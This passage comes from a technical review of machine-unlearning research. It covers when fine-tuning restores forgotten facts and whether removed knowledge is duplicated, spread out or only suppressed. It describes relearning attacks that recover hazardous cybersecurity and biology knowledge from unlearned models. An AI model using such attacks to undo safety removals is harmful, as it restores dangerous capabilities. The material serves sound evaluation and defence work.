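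How often fine-tuning restored the pair also depended on the kind of text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, lists of English female names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each did so 9% of the time. These texts differ in language, form and content, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the fine-tuning text matters more than its topic. They reexamined the BLUR benchmark, where earlier results had shown more recovery with more topically relevant text. Those experiments made one pass over each text collection, so larger collections got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every collection the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, the advantage of relevant text largely disappeared.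 On one benchmark, meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did.

They then compared two training sets on TOFU. The forgotten questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as the author's birthplace and date of birth. One training set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors. To compare the form of two sentences, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

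similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence).

The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set about different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set restored none of the names, while fine-tuning on the second brought names back within a few steps. As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors, and it produced none of their names with either set.

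The result is especially striking because the first set contained the missing names. For example, a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born includes the name the model has to produce. But the sets also differ in the type of answer, which may matter as much as the wording. The second set trains the model to answer with a person's name, while the first mostly trains it to answer with something else.

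Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason why fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back. They split each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the template more than the loss on the name. Training on similar questions restored the template, and the model then produced the name again.

A simple approximation shows how this can happen. If v is a forgotten text and r is a relearning text, one small training step on r changes the loss on v by about

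−η ∇L_v · ∇L_r,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and η is the step size. The loss on v falls when the two gradients point in similar directions. Yoon and colleagues measured this alignment and found it much stronger for the questions about different authors. Alignment can't supply a name that the weights don't contain, however, which is why the control model produced none.

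They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the rewritten questions, the similar questions no longer brought the names back.

Fine-tuning may also raise scores on forgotten material by repairing general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that gradient ascent had almost completely ruined. A relearning test improved its score on the forgotten material by 16.5 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26.3% to 54.5%. Regaining the ability to interpret questions may improve a model's multiple-choice scores even without the specific knowledge, so testers should also measure accuracy on unrelated material.

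### Forgotten images

It is hard to say exactly what a language model would know if it had never read certain texts. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided this problem by using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten images. They define an unlearned model as resistant to relearning if, after the same additional training, it does no better on the forgotten images than the retrained model.

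They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and unlearned 500 images of airplanes. They chose atypical airplanes because a classifier can recognize typical ones without having trained on them. The retrained model was nearly perfect on typical images from the start, which left nothing to measure.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten airplane images was around 50%, close to that of the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned models for ten more passes over the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for several methods, including one that assigned random labels to the forgotten images and one that changed their representations. The retrained model stayed near 50%. They found the same contrast when unlearning atypical images from all ten classes.

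This comparison rules out the possibility that the retain set teaches the model to recognize unusual airplanes, because the retrained model would have learned to recognize them too. Replacing the retain set with images that the model had never trained on weakened the effect somewhat, so images from the original training seem to help restore the old behavior.

Two measurements predicted which methods would resist. The first was the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences. The second, called linear mode connectivity, tests the models on the straight line between them,

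θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_u, for t from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all along the line between their weights, and separated by a barrier if it collapses partway. A barrier separated the retrained model from the original, while the methods most vulnerable to relearning produced models that were connected to the original and had moved only a short distance from it.

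Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design new methods. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Another, Weight Dist Reg, trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. A third creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two models. The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. The third was less effective, and distance between the weights predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did.

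The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. Moving the weights a long way doesn't guarantee removal, either. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, does this but leaves the network's outputs and everything it has learned unchanged. Distance is a useful predictor for methods that move the weights by disrupting the old solution, such as adding noise.

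### When fine-tuning fails to restore a model

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies when unlearning can be reversed. The paper calls unlearning catastrophic if it also destroys performance on the retain set, and reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forget set. The ideal is irreversible unlearning that leaves other knowledge intact.

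They made a language model, Yi-6B, unlearn 100 successive batches of text from scientific abstracts and computer code, then fine-tuned it on all the forgotten text. The table gives results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The last column shows how far unlearning moved the model's representations of forget-set text, averaged over layers and measured along the two directions in which the original representations varied most.

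| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning → relearning | Retain accuracy after unlearning → relearning | Representation shift after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | 0 |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined but recovered completely. Its recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that knowledge had survived, because the fine-tuning data contained that text. Its recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence, since the model did not train on that text again. Xu and colleagues explain that small weight changes near the output can destroy accuracy while leaving most of the model's representations intact.

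They propose using the representation shift to predict whether a model can recover. The shift clearly separates the cases in the table, but the only model that didn't recover could no longer do anything. A large shift may therefore indicate only that unlearning destroyed the model, not that it removed the intended knowledge.

Xu and colleagues also report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with less general damage, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. The damage to retained knowledge was still considerable, as retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4% and recovered only to 53.5%. In their main experiments, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. They included no forget-set text here, so the result doesn't show that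 the forgetting would withstand that harder test.

How much knowledge fine-tuning brings back also depends on the unlearning objective. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set and measured how easily a short prompt could make them reproduce the rest of an answer. NPO models reproduced the least by the end, while RMU models rebounded more sharply with ordinary weight updates. A model trained only on the retain set reproduced little throughout. Such comparisons are clearest when the methods start from the same level of forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by comparing checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set.

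### Recovery from a single copy

A relearning test with the right controls can prove that information remained in the weights after unlearning. Suppose a model is trained on unrelated facts after unlearning and then answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, where each option is equally likely to be correct. Specifying an answer takes two bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the model must have had at least 0.64 bits of information about each answer on average. If the training facts supplied none of this information, it came from the weights that remained after unlearning.

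But the test doesn't show that the weights contained more than one copy. Deeb and Roger constructed a case in which a single copy would be enough for recovery. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half alone. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays remained at 82%. After they retrained the model on some of the forgotten birthdays, accuracy on the rest rose to 83%.

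As in Samanta and colleagues' small network, the frozen first half kept everything it had stored, and unlearning could only stop the second half from using it. The recovery would look the same whether the first half had stored each birthday once or several times.

Yoon and colleagues' results are also consistent with suppression, since repairing a sentence template was enough to recover the name. Redundancy could also lead to recovery if unlearning destroyed the copy of the information that the model normally used and fine-tuning taught it to use another. Distinguishing suppression from redundancy requires inspecting the model's weights and activations.

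A failure to recover the knowledge doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Recovery can also depend on the training settings. They tested a model that other researchers had designed to resist fine-tuning, and after searching extensively over learning rates and training lengths, they got it to perform as well as the original model did after the same fine-tuning.

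## Whether unlearned knowledge is duplicated, spread out or only suppressed

If training on other material brings back an unlearned fact, information about that fact must have survived in the weights. Unlearning may have destroyed one copy and missed another. The model may instead have stored the fact once, spread over many weights, and unlearning may have changed that stored information only partly. Or the information may be intact but blocked from affecting the output.

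### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model names the novelist's birthplace correctly whenever its score for the right answer is above 5, and that score was 10 before unlearning.

- With two copies, either could supply the whole 10, but the output reads only one of them. Unlearning sets that copy to zero, and a little fine-tuning connects the output to the other.
- With a spread-out code, ten sites contribute 1 each. Unlearning cuts each contribution to 0.3, for a total of 3.
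- With suppression, one site still contributes 10, but a new unit subtracts 8, which leaves 2.

The model fails the quiz in all three cases, but it responds differently to further changes.

| Test on the unlearned model | Another copy survives | One spread-out code, partly changed | Code intact, output blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one changed site | Full recovery | Slight recovery, more with each further site | Full recovery, if the site is the block |
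| Delete several sites, then try to recover the fact | Recovery works until the last copy goes | Recovery gets weaker with each site | Deleting the stored form prevents recovery; deleting the block brings the answer back |
| Compare the weights with the original | One copy has changed and another has not | Many weights have moved part of the way | The storing weights have hardly moved, and others now oppose the answer |

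In the spread-out case, restoring one site raises the score only from 3 to 3.7, and three sites must be restored for it to pass 5. Restoring a site requires a saved copy of the original model. Deletion tests need a new probe or more fine-tuning after each deletion, because the unlearned model already fails the quiz. Self-repair can also make their results misleading, since later components may respond to a deletion even if they hold no copy of the knowledge.

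The boundary between a partly changed encoding and a suppressed one isn't sharp, because a small change to many weights can block an output.

### A network with readable weights

In a large language model, it is hard to tell which weights store a fact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, by Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, avoids this problem by studying two-layer networks whose weights people can read directly. The networks learn logical formulas such as "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)". Each bracketed group is a clause, and the network should output yes if every variable in at least one clause is true. Some units in the first layer have large positive weights on a clause's variables and push the output toward yes. Others respond to variables that don't complete a clause and push the output toward no.

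Each clause stands for one concept, and the researchers tried three ways of making the network unlearn one or two concepts. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original network on data without the target clause. The researchers chose settings that stopped the network from recognizing the target clause but preserved the others.

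They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for up to 60 epochs and counted a clause as recovered once the network classified 80% of the examples that satisfied it as positive. The table gives median times for the runs that recovered. Cosine distance compares the direction of a clause's weights before and after unlearning, with 0 meaning the same direction and 1 a right angle.

| Method | Cosine distance, units that push toward yes | Epochs to recover, target examples | Epochs to recover, other clauses only | Runs that did not recover with other clauses only |
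|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | none recovered | 100% |

Gradient ascent made the network fail on the clause while hardly changing the direction of its weights. To see how this can happen, suppose a unit gives each of four variables a weight of 1 and outputs only the amount by which their weighted sum exceeds 3.5. When all four are true, it outputs 0.5. If unlearning lowers each weight to 0.85, the sum is 3.4 and the unit outputs 0. The weights still point in the same direction, so their cosine distance from the original weights is 0, and raising each of them by 0.03 switches the unit on again.

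Cosine distance doesn't measure changes in length, so a distance of 0.000 alone doesn't show how much the weights shrank. But Kodama and colleagues also display the weights, which remained very close to the original after gradient ascent and the task vector method, so suppression best fits the results for these two methods.

Distillation is harder to interpret. The distance compares units in the same position, and a network trained from different random weights would probably detect each clause with different units, so we would expect a distance near 1 even if the new network had learned the target clause. The recovery tests are better evidence that the clause was gone, since training on other clauses never restored it. Training on all the clauses, including the target, also failed to restore it within 60 epochs. The researchers suggest that the new network's encoding of the other clauses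 doesn't easily accommodate another one.

These recovery times depend only on correct yes answers, so a network that had just become more likely to answer yes in general would also count as recovered. A stronger test would also require few false positives.

Entanglement seems to help recovery. When clauses shared variables, training on the other clauses restored the target in 83% of gradient-ascent runs, up from 46%, and in all of the task-vector runs. Strengthening a shared variable's weight for one clause can also strengthen it for another.

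Kodama and colleagues then asked whether recovery retraced the path of unlearning. For each unit and clause, let d₀ be the weight change that would take the unlearned network back to the original, and d_f the change that fine-tuning actually made. They measured

parallel fraction = (length of the part of d_f parallel to d₀) / (length of d_f).

For the target clause, the average was between 0.97 and 1.00 after the task vector method and between 0.85 and 1.00 after gradient ascent. Random changes would give an average of about 0.42 for clauses of four variables and 0.29 for clauses of eight. The researchers conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift doesn't explain it well.

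The result is evidence against random drift, but weaker evidence that the network retraced its path. The fraction ignores sign, so moving further away from the original would also count as parallel. The variables in a clause also play interchangeable roles, so training tends to raise or lower their weights together, and any two such changes are nearly parallel, whatever caused them. The clauses that the researchers had not tried to remove also had high fractions, between 0.91 and 1.00 with the task vector method.

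### When the stored form can change too

Samanta and colleagues recovered feature B by restoring one bias. The compressing half of their small network was frozen, however, so training could not have removed B's stored form. They also tested what happens when that half can change.

Their unlearning objective did not require the network to stop detecting B. It still rewarded accurate reconstruction of all sixteen features but added a penalty on the square of B's output. If B has size t, the best output y minimizes

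(y − t)²/16 + y²,

which gives y = t/17. Dividing B's output by 17 would have satisfied this objective and left detection at 0.853, its value before unlearning. Training pushed many of the outputs below the activation threshold instead, so that they were exactly zero.

When the compressing half could train as fast as the rest, the vector that represented B shrank from length 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave a detection score of 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matching networks whose compressing half was frozen. A linear probe's score also fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but a nonlinear probe made of decision trees still reached 0.722, down from 0.931.

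The nonlinear probe may have relied on tiny differences preserved by the network's numerical precision. Each feature is absent 90% of the time, so all fifteen others are absent in about 21% of inputs. In those inputs, the four compressed numbers are exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with it. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the representation's original typical size, the tree probe fell to 0.502. Some information about B had survived, but too weakly to withstand modest noise.

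In further experiments, the researchers traced the shrinkage to the other fifteen outputs. Training only those outputs reduced B's vector to 0.0025, even though B's own output had no loss. When they kept B out of the inputs, the vector stayed at 0.2. Training only B's output left it at 0.176.

They explain this with a result about interference. B is independent of the other features, so it can't help predict them, but it can disturb their outputs. Let v be B's vector, σ² its variance and n the number of features. If everything else is fixed and the outputs respond linearly, the error on the other features is

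L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where H measures how strongly those outputs respond to each direction. Training lowers this error by shrinking every part of v that affects the other outputs.

In the logical networks, training on other clauses often restored the target, but here training on other features weakened it. This may be because shared variables in the logical networks helped with other clauses, while B only interfered with other features. So training on retained material can undo unlearning or complete it, depending on how the concepts overlap.

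The bias repair also failed in a deeper network with an extra trainable layer, where detection reached only 0.538 after the repair, compared with 0.787 before unlearning. In another version, which used an activation function with no sharp cutoff, the typical output for B fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but detection stayed at 0.851 without any repair. One repair can therefore fail even when information remains, and a tiny output can still reveal the concept. These are small networks with known features, and the repair needs a bias saved from an earlier version.

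### Image classifiers that change their last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is an obvious place to block access to knowledge. It has one weight vector per category, and the classifier outputs the category whose vector gives the highest score. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested how much unlearning depends on this layer.

In one experiment, researchers made a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn one category by training it with random labels for that category's images. Accuracy on the category fell to 0.00% whether they updated the whole network or only the last layer. Accuracy on the other nine categories was 92.93% when they updated the whole network and 93.39% when they updated only the last layer. Updating only the last layer leaves the representation that reaches it unchanged.

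They also derive what gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set does to a last layer. They assume that the representations of each category have gathered at their average, μ, and that these averages stay fixed. The forgotten category's weight vector then becomes

w = −(1 − γ)μ, with γ between 0 and 1.

The label's vector now points away from the images it used to match, so the model no longer gives them that label. Reversing this one vector would undo most of the change.

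When unlearning can alter the whole network, a probe helps show whether the representations changed as well. After random-label training, a new linear probe recognized the forgotten category 92.49% of the time, compared with 94.02% in the original network. But a probe on a network that had never trained on the category reached 77.35%, so only about 15 points are evidence of incomplete unlearning. Some other methods brought the probe below that baseline. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was higher in the network that had never trained on the category (85.20%) than in the original (75.00%), so the baseline has to be measured separately for each experiment.

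Gao and colleagues found better evidence for suppression using a version of the network in which each weight vector in the last layer always equals its category's average representation. Unlearning therefore can't turn the vector away from that category's images. In this version, random-label training left accuracy on the forgotten category at 80.70%, compared with 0.00% in the ordinary network, so most of its apparent success had depended on a mismatch between the last layer and the representations. Some methods depend less on the last layer. UNSIR, which damages the network with specially constructed noise and then repairs it, still lowered accuracy to 12.91% and the linear probe's accuracy to 31.16%.

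### Residue with a direction

Other image classifiers look more like the partly changed code. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan trained ten networks from scratch without the forgotten category and measured the average shift from the original network's representations to those of the retrained networks. This shift gives the direction in which full retraining would move the representations.

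Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images. It is 1 when the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale. On images of the forgotten category, the retrained networks averaged 0.80 with one another. The original network scored 0.58 against them, and a network unlearned with a method called SSD scored only 0.60.

On the forgotten category, SSD's average shift in the representations had a cosine of 0.88 with the shift from retraining, so SSD moved them in roughly the right direction. For several methods, however, similarity to the retrained networks was lowest along the direction of the retraining shift, so the remaining difference was not just random error. Unlearning may have moved the representations only part of the way, but moving them too far or unevenly could also lower the similarity.

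A relearning test with five forgotten images gives some evidence that removal was incomplete. The SSD networks recovered 90% accuracy on the forgotten category after 25 to 35 epochs, while the retrained networks needed 44 to 48, and three of the ten retrained networks did not reach 90%. Networks treated with another method, SCRUB, recovered within 5 epochs, but their accuracy on every other category fell to zero, as it would if they gave every image the forgotten label. Networks treated with a third method, Amnesiac, never recovered in the test, although their similarity (CKA) to the retrained networks was only 0.09, so a network can be very different from a retrained one without being easy to restore.

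In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that retraining without a small part of the data can produce a feature the original network never had.

In one example, a label y is either 1 or −1 and can be predicted in two ways. One input always has the same sign as y. The product of two other inputs is 0.01y in 99% of the data points and −0.99y in the remaining 1%. Over all the data, the product is uncorrelated with y, because 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. A network trained on everything therefore learns to use only the first input. If we delete the 1%, the product predicts y perfectly, and in the long run a network retrained from scratch relies on it much more than on the first input.

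An unlearned network may differ from a retrained one because it lacks a feature that the retrained one learned, even if it kept none of the knowledge it was meant to lose. Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a small vision transformer. Some left the features close to those of the original network, while others changed them a great deal without bringing them closer to those of a retrained network. Before interpreting a mismatch as residual knowledge, researchers need to check which features are missing and which are left over.

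### Neurons that oppose the answer

The most direct evidence of suppression in language models comes from neurons that lower the probability of a forgotten answer. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for these neurons in 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, mostly after the models had unlearned facts about celebrities.

They estimated each neuron's influence with the score

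activation × slope of the answer's probability with respect to that activation.

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of −0.1 scores −0.2, so it lowers the answer's probability. If unlearning removes a fact, the positive scores for its answer should shrink. Yang and colleagues found that, with most methods, the negative scores grew more than the positive ones shrank. The neurons that originally raised the answer's probability still did so, but other neurons now lowered it.

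Most of this new opposition after gradient difference was in the parts of attention that determine which tokens a head attends to. This could break the link between a person's name and the associated facts. The positive scores fell mainly in the last layers.

Yang and colleagues also examined the middle layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's representations directly into word scores. They compared the scores of the correct answer and one random wrong answer. After gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in some layers, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those layers still held information about the answer, since choosing the lower-scoring option would be right about 80% of the time.

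The next experiment tested whether preventing the opposition would make unlearning more durable. It introduced SSIUU, which is gradient difference with an added penalty on changes in negative scores. After unlearning, each model was retrained on a tenth of the forget set and tested on the rest. Llama's accuracy reached 48.13% after ordinary gradient difference and 14.81% after SSIUU, while Qwen's reached 27.78% and 4.76%.

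These percentages overstate recovery. The questions had three options, and the researchers stopped unlearning when the model answered about a third of them correctly. They kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, so accuracy started at 0%. Random changes in the model's guesses could raise it to 33% without any knowledge returning, so of the two results, only the 48.13% is clear evidence of recovery. After retraining on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forget set, no method in the Llama comparison exceeded 33.33%, although two methods did on Qwen.

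The attribution scores and the SSIUU result both support suppression, but the scores are estimates based on gradients. A more direct test would be to switch off the opposing neurons in the unlearned model and check whether the answers return for the right questions without retraining.

Yang and colleagues also found some evidence that the knowledge was spread out. SSIUU reduced positive scores across many layers and modules, which suggests that many parts of the model had contributed to the answer. This doesn't show whether any one of them could have produced the answer alone, which is what matters for redundancy.

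### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, draw a similar distinction for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. They separate avoidance from destruction. A model that avoids churches draws something else when prompted with "church", but it can still draw a church. After destruction, the model is unlikely to draw a church whatever the prompt.

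Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on 13 concepts and generated more than 100,000 images. Their most informative test keeps the original prompt but adds extra noise at each step, which lets the generation process depart from the path it would otherwise follow in the edited model. With this added noise, models edited with UCE, ESD-x or ESD-u produced images of churches again, sometimes where searches for a better prompt had failed. Random noise contains no information about what a church looks like, so that information must have come from the model.

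The other tests give the edited model more information about the concept. In one, it fills in the missing middle of a picture of the concept. In another, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps and the edited model completes the image. Success in either test shows that the edited model can continue an image of the concept, but much of the necessary information may come from the surrounding pixels or the unfinished image. The researchers also used a separately trained classifier to steer generation toward the concept, which adds outside information.

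As the researchers increased the strength of each erasure method, gradient ascent and the task vector method degraded the images gradually, as expected if they destroyed the knowledge. ESD switched more abruptly to other subjects. But gradual degradation doesn't prove destruction, because models edited with the task vector method could still fill in recognizable pictures of the erased concepts. In the logical networks of Kodama and colleagues, both methods left the weights that encoded the target almost unchanged.

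Lu and colleagues conclude that most of the methods they tested rely on avoidance, steering the model away from the concept. This counts as suppression here, because the model can still produce the concept once something disrupts the steering. Avoidance could work this way whether the model holds one copy of the concept or several.

### What "redundant" means in an audit

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) apply partial information decomposition to a model before and after unlearning. Let B be the original model's representation of a text, U the unlearned model's representation of the same text, and Y whether the text belongs to the forget set. They call the information about Y that only B carries "unlearned knowledge", and the information about Y that B and U share "residual knowledge". The standard term for the shared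 part is "redundant information", which is easy to misread here because the two sources are the earlier and later versions of the model. The measurement can't count the copies inside either version, as these small representations show. Each y is one copy of a one-bit concept.

| Before unlearning | After unlearning | Shared information about y | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (y, 0) | (y, 0) | 1 bit | 1 |
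| (y, y) | (0, y) | 1 bit | 1 |
| (y, y) | (y, y) | 1 bit | 2 |
| (y, y) | (0, 0) | 0 bits | 0 |

The case in the first row has no redundant encoding, yet its redundant information is as high as in the next two rows. A high score therefore means that information survived unlearning, but it can't distinguish between duplicate copies, a partly changed code and suppression.

To estimate the shared part, Goel and colleagues train one linear probe on B and another on U, and push the two probes to give the same prediction for each text. Their estimate is the uncertainty in Y minus the probes' average loss. If the probes can predict Y well while agreeing, both representations must contain much of the same information about it. The estimate is a lower bound because linear probes can miss information that isn't encoded linearly.

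Goel and colleagues report that probes could identify forget-set texts after every major unlearning method they tested, and that models with more residual information were more vulnerable to attacks that try to reconstruct the forgotten data. The residual-information score is therefore useful as a warning of privacy risks, but it is based only on whether a text was in the forget set, not on what the text says. If the forget set differs from other text in topic or style, a probe may recognize forget-set texts even in a model that was never trained on them.

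Besides probes, audits of internal information can use activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score based on this method. The score is meant to avoid the extra training and dataset-specific adjustments that other internal tests often need.

An audit for duplicate copies would apply the decomposition to two parts of the same unlearned model, such as its embeddings and a middle layer. Finding shared information wouldn't be enough to show duplication, because the middle layer may have received it from the embeddings. The auditor would also have to delete the information from each part separately and check whether the model can still recover the fact from the other.

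*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* comes closer to showing duplicate copies than most work on unlearning. It reports that some knowledge returns through unedited embeddings, which suggests that a source survives outside the edited weights, as the duplicate-copy explanation predicts. The evidence would be stronger if experiments showed that the MLPs and the embeddings could each supply the same facts without the other. The cases involving moved last layers, opposing neurons and redirected prompts fit suppression better, because the experiments found a change that could hide the knowledge while much of its stored form remained, though they don't rule out additional copies.

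### Facts that other facts imply

A model may also recover a fact it no longer stores. Suppose unlearning removes every trace of the World Health Organization's founding year but leaves the fact that the organization celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2023. The model can then calculate 2023 − 75 = 1948.

No unlearning method can prevent this while preserving both the anniversary and the year of the celebration. Let Y be the forgotten answer and R the retained facts. If R determines Y, and someone can extract R from the unlearned weights U(θ), they can also compute Y. It follows that

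I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y),

so the weights still contain all the information about the answer. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires this quantity to be zero. The developer must either remove some of the retained facts as well or accept that the answer remains deducible.

The retained facts often only narrow the possibilities. If they reduce eight equally likely years to two, they provide two of the three bits needed to identify the right one. A model that can use these facts will guess the year correctly half the time instead of one time in eight, even if unlearning removed the year completely.

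This arrangement counts as redundant encoding in the original model, because the year can be recalled directly or calculated using the anniversary. A search for duplicate copies of the year would miss the calculation, since no single retained fact contains the year. To prevent the calculation, unlearning has to remove one of the facts it uses.

Whether deduction counts as a failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. A model trained from scratch without the founding year could also calculate it if it learned the other facts, so the unlearned model would still meet the usual standard of matching a retrained model. But if the aim was to keep someone's address secret or make dangerous instructions unavailable, a model that could deduce the information would defeat that aim.

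In a relearning test, a model may seem to recover a stored fact when it is actually deducing it. For example, fine-tuning on some founding years might teach the model to calculate others from anniversaries. Deeb and Roger reduced this risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess from one another, but other facts in the model could still imply them. A test could compare two groups of unlearned facts that the model answered equally accurately before unlearning, where retained facts imply only one group. If fine-tuning restores only the implied facts, the model is probably deducing them. Stored information is the better explanation if both groups return equally.

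## Methods that try to remove every copy

If unlearned knowledge returns because a second copy survived, a method that removes every copy should prevent its return. Several recent methods resist relearning much better than gradient ascent or NPO, but they may do so for other reasons, such as making fine-tuning slower or destroying a single copy more thoroughly.

### Changing the minor components

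*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measures how unlearning changes Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations on forget-set text along their principal components. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and the first few, the dominant components, account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along the dominant components and hardly changed the minor ones. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant components, but much less of the change along the minor ones.

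The paper explains this with a simplified model of training, in which the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights. If the relearning text has the same dominant components as the forget set, relearning reverses about this fraction of the change along component k:

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T),

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 95% of the change along one component. In the same number of steps, it reverses only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

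Minor component unlearning (MCU) tries to put the changes where relearning is slow.

1. Compute the mean and the main principal components of the original model's representations of forget-set text.
2. Project these directions out of the current representation.
3. Apply an existing unlearning loss to what remains, so that the loss mainly rewards changes along the minor components.

One such loss, MLP Breaking, pushes each MLP output to be orthogonal to its original value. The strongest results come from combining it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients before each weight update.

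The relearning test follows Deeb and Roger's design, with 80% of the unlearned facts used for retraining. The table shows accuracy on the other 20%.

| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity, after unlearning → relearning | Hazardous biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
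| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The combination with MCU reduces general knowledge only slightly. Accuracy on a broad exam benchmark fell from 65.1% in the original model to between 63.8% and 64.7%.

The paper emphasizes how much accuracy rises during relearning. On cybersecurity, adding MCU reduced this rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of that reduction came from a higher starting accuracy. Accuracy after relearning is a fairer comparison because the model without MCU started at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU lowered it by another 5.6.

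A second attack fine-tuned the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations. This raised cybersecurity accuracy from 25.2% to 58.6% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when it had been unlearned with CIR and MCU. Someone who has the original model doesn't need to attack the unlearned one, but the test shows that MCU's resistance isn't limited to one fine-tuning objective.

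Slow reversal explains MCU's result without assuming that the dominant and minor components hold separate copies of the knowledge. If the dominant components did hold a copy that the model could use by itself, MCU should have left much of it in place, because its loss ignores those components, and relearning should have found it. This argument isn't conclusive, since the weight updates can still affect the dominant components to some extent. In the simplified model, a long enough relearning attack would eventually succeed, although the paper also argues that relearning gradients along the minor components tend to cancel out across examples.

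### Searching for alternative paths

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for alternative paths directly. It treats a language model as a graph of connected components and searches for a circuit, a small part of the graph that reproduces the model's answers on a dataset. Some parts of a circuit behave like an OR gate, in which component C stays active as long as A or B is active.

In an OR gate, either A or B is enough to activate C. Corrupting one component at a time misses these gates, just as it missed most of GPT-2's backup name movers. If we corrupt only A during a normal run, B keeps C active. But if we start from a run in which both are corrupted and restore only A, C becomes active again. CLUE therefore tests each connection both by corrupting it in a normal run and by restoring it in a corrupted one.

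| Type of gate | Corrupting one input of a normal run has a large effect | Restoring one input of a corrupted run has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
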